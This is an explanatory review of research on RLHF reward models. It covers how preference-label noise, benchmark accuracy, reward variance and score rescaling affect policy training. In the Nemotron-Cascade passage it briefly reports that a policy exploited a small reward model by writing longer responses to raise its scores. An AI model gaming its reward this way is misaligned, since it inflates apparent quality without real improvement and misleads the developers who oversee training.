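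Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how noisy preference labels affect summaries and chatbot replies in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They labeled the data with a reward model larger than the policy, added noise that reversed some of the labels, and trained the policy on them with DPO. They then used the same reward model to compare the trained policy's outputs with those of the starting policy. When fewer than 30 percent of labels were reversed, reversing another 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat the starting policy with 45 percent of labels reversed, but not with 50 percent.

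If 15 to 28 percent of labels are flipped in ordinary annotation, it falls on the less steep part of this curve. Gao and colleagues say that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are noisy, but several of the figures they cite measure how often judges disagree, not how often labels are wrong.

They also compared three kinds of noise at the same overall rate: uniform flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from an imprecise judge. All three did similar damage. But none of them systematically favoured one kind of response, so the comparison didn't test whether a shared bias is worse than random noise.

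Neither a stronger KL penalty nor more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality helped when errors were concentrated on pairs of similar quality, even though it discarded more than half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped at the same rate across all pairs. The filter also used scores from the reward model that had defined the correct labels, which a real developer wouldn't have.

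The theory developed by Im and Li helps to explain the shape of the curve. They assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, with a different correct response for each, and they analyse a limited number of training steps. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate stays near zero for flip rates up to

1/2 − C × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of pairs and C depends on how tight the clusters are. Going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 brings this limit about eight times closer to one half. Near one half, the error rate rises roughly in a straight line until the model is guessing.

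Im and Li expect the result to hold for the average flip rate when rates vary between samples. That is plausible when one rule separates all the pairs, but a model could still learn the wrong preferences from a distinct group of misleading pairs on which most labels are wrong. In both their theory and their experiments, they judge the trained policy by whether it ranks pairs correctly, and a policy can do that without writing better responses.

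### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. On their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, except in a category where several answers are right. They scored 113 reward models on it, then had each one pick the best of 16 responses on tests of maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on these tests was 0.87.

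Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. That policy initially averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests, and a comparable model trained with DPO scored 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model.

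Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policies trained on them. These reward models had started from a different model than the policy had, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than download the finished reward model.

Other studies agree that accuracy is little help in choosing among good reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, a higher RewardBench score correlated with a worse policy. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same policy. The largest gave the best results on a chat benchmark, but a higher RewardBench score didn't always mean a better policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward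 model mattered more. The policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer responses when trained with the smallest reward model, but its responses stayed about the same length with the largest.

For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on one benchmark and the trained policies' performance, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checked the reasoning behind each verdict. The accuracies all lay between about 73 and 76 percent, which would weaken the correlation even if accuracy mattered a great deal over a wider range. Shang and colleagues instead weighted ranking errors by how much they would harm training. This usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

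The gap arises partly because the policy's responses change during training. Bai and colleagues' reward model ranked 74 percent of pairs correctly when the responses came from their early models, but only 67 percent when they came from policies already trained on human feedback. Two good responses are harder to tell apart. In another experiment, they split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy on scores from one of the two. The reward models agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used for training began to score the policy's responses higher than the other did.

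### Reward variance

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be slow to teach a policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for responses the policy is likely to write to the same prompt. If they all score nearly the same, the policy has little reason to change. The paper proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as

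(reward variance)^(−1/3)

whatever the accuracy. Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one policy may be a slow teacher for another.

To test the theory, the team treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several imperfect substitutes. They also created a reward model that kept ArmoRM's rankings but moved the scores closer together. The table shows three of the reward models and their accuracy on both the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback's.

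| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Early in training, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

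These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the team designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful. With longer training, the imperfect models' advantage disappeared, and true reward could start to fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to improve true reward as much. For best-of-n sampling, variance doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

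### When rescaling undoes the effect of noise

Label noise moves a reward model's scores closer together, so it could slow policy training even where accuracy hardly changes. On close pairs, uniform noise with flip rate e multiplies reward gaps by 1 − 2e, and so reward variance by (1 − 2e)². Variance falls to about half at a flip rate of 15 percent and to about a fifth at 28 percent. At 28 percent, the minimum training time in the theorem by Razin and colleagues rises by a factor of 1.7.

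If every gap shrinks by the same factor, a developer can undo this completely. At a flip rate of 28 percent, multiplying all scores by 2.27 restores the original gaps. Cutting the KL penalty β to 44 percent of its value instead leads to the same policy. Many training pipelines do something similar automatically by putting rewards on a standard scale. Razin and colleagues also normalised their reward models, so the differences in variance they found remained after an overall rescaling.

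Rescaling works less well when noise shrinks some gaps more than others. A multiplier big enough to restore the large gaps, which shrink the most, exaggerates the small ones. A single multiplier also can't correct for different flip rates across categories. In the earlier example of chat and code, doubling every score would still give chat more than twice the reward code gets for an equally clear improvement.

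Some algorithms, such as GRPO, usually rescale the rewards for each prompt separately. This gives chat and code equal influence, but it also magnifies meaningless differences between scores. If eight responses to a prompt are equally good but error makes their scores differ by a tenth of a point, dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as the ones for any other prompt.

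Rescaling also can't recover information lost to flipped labels. Suppose one response should score 1 point higher than another, and the reward model's estimate of the gap has a standard error of 0.5. At a flip rate of 28 percent, the gap shrinks to 0.44 while the standard error stays about the same. Multiplying by 2.27 restores the gap to 1 but raises the standard error to 1.14, so the policy has a much better chance of earning reward for the worse response than it would with clean labels.

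How much this matters depends on whether the noise has left accuracy unchanged. In experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, replacing half the labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. If the noise had only shrunk the gaps between rewards, a developer could correct them by multiplying the rewards by a constant. But a loss of nearly 9 points means that the order of many responses has changed, and correcting that takes more or better labels.
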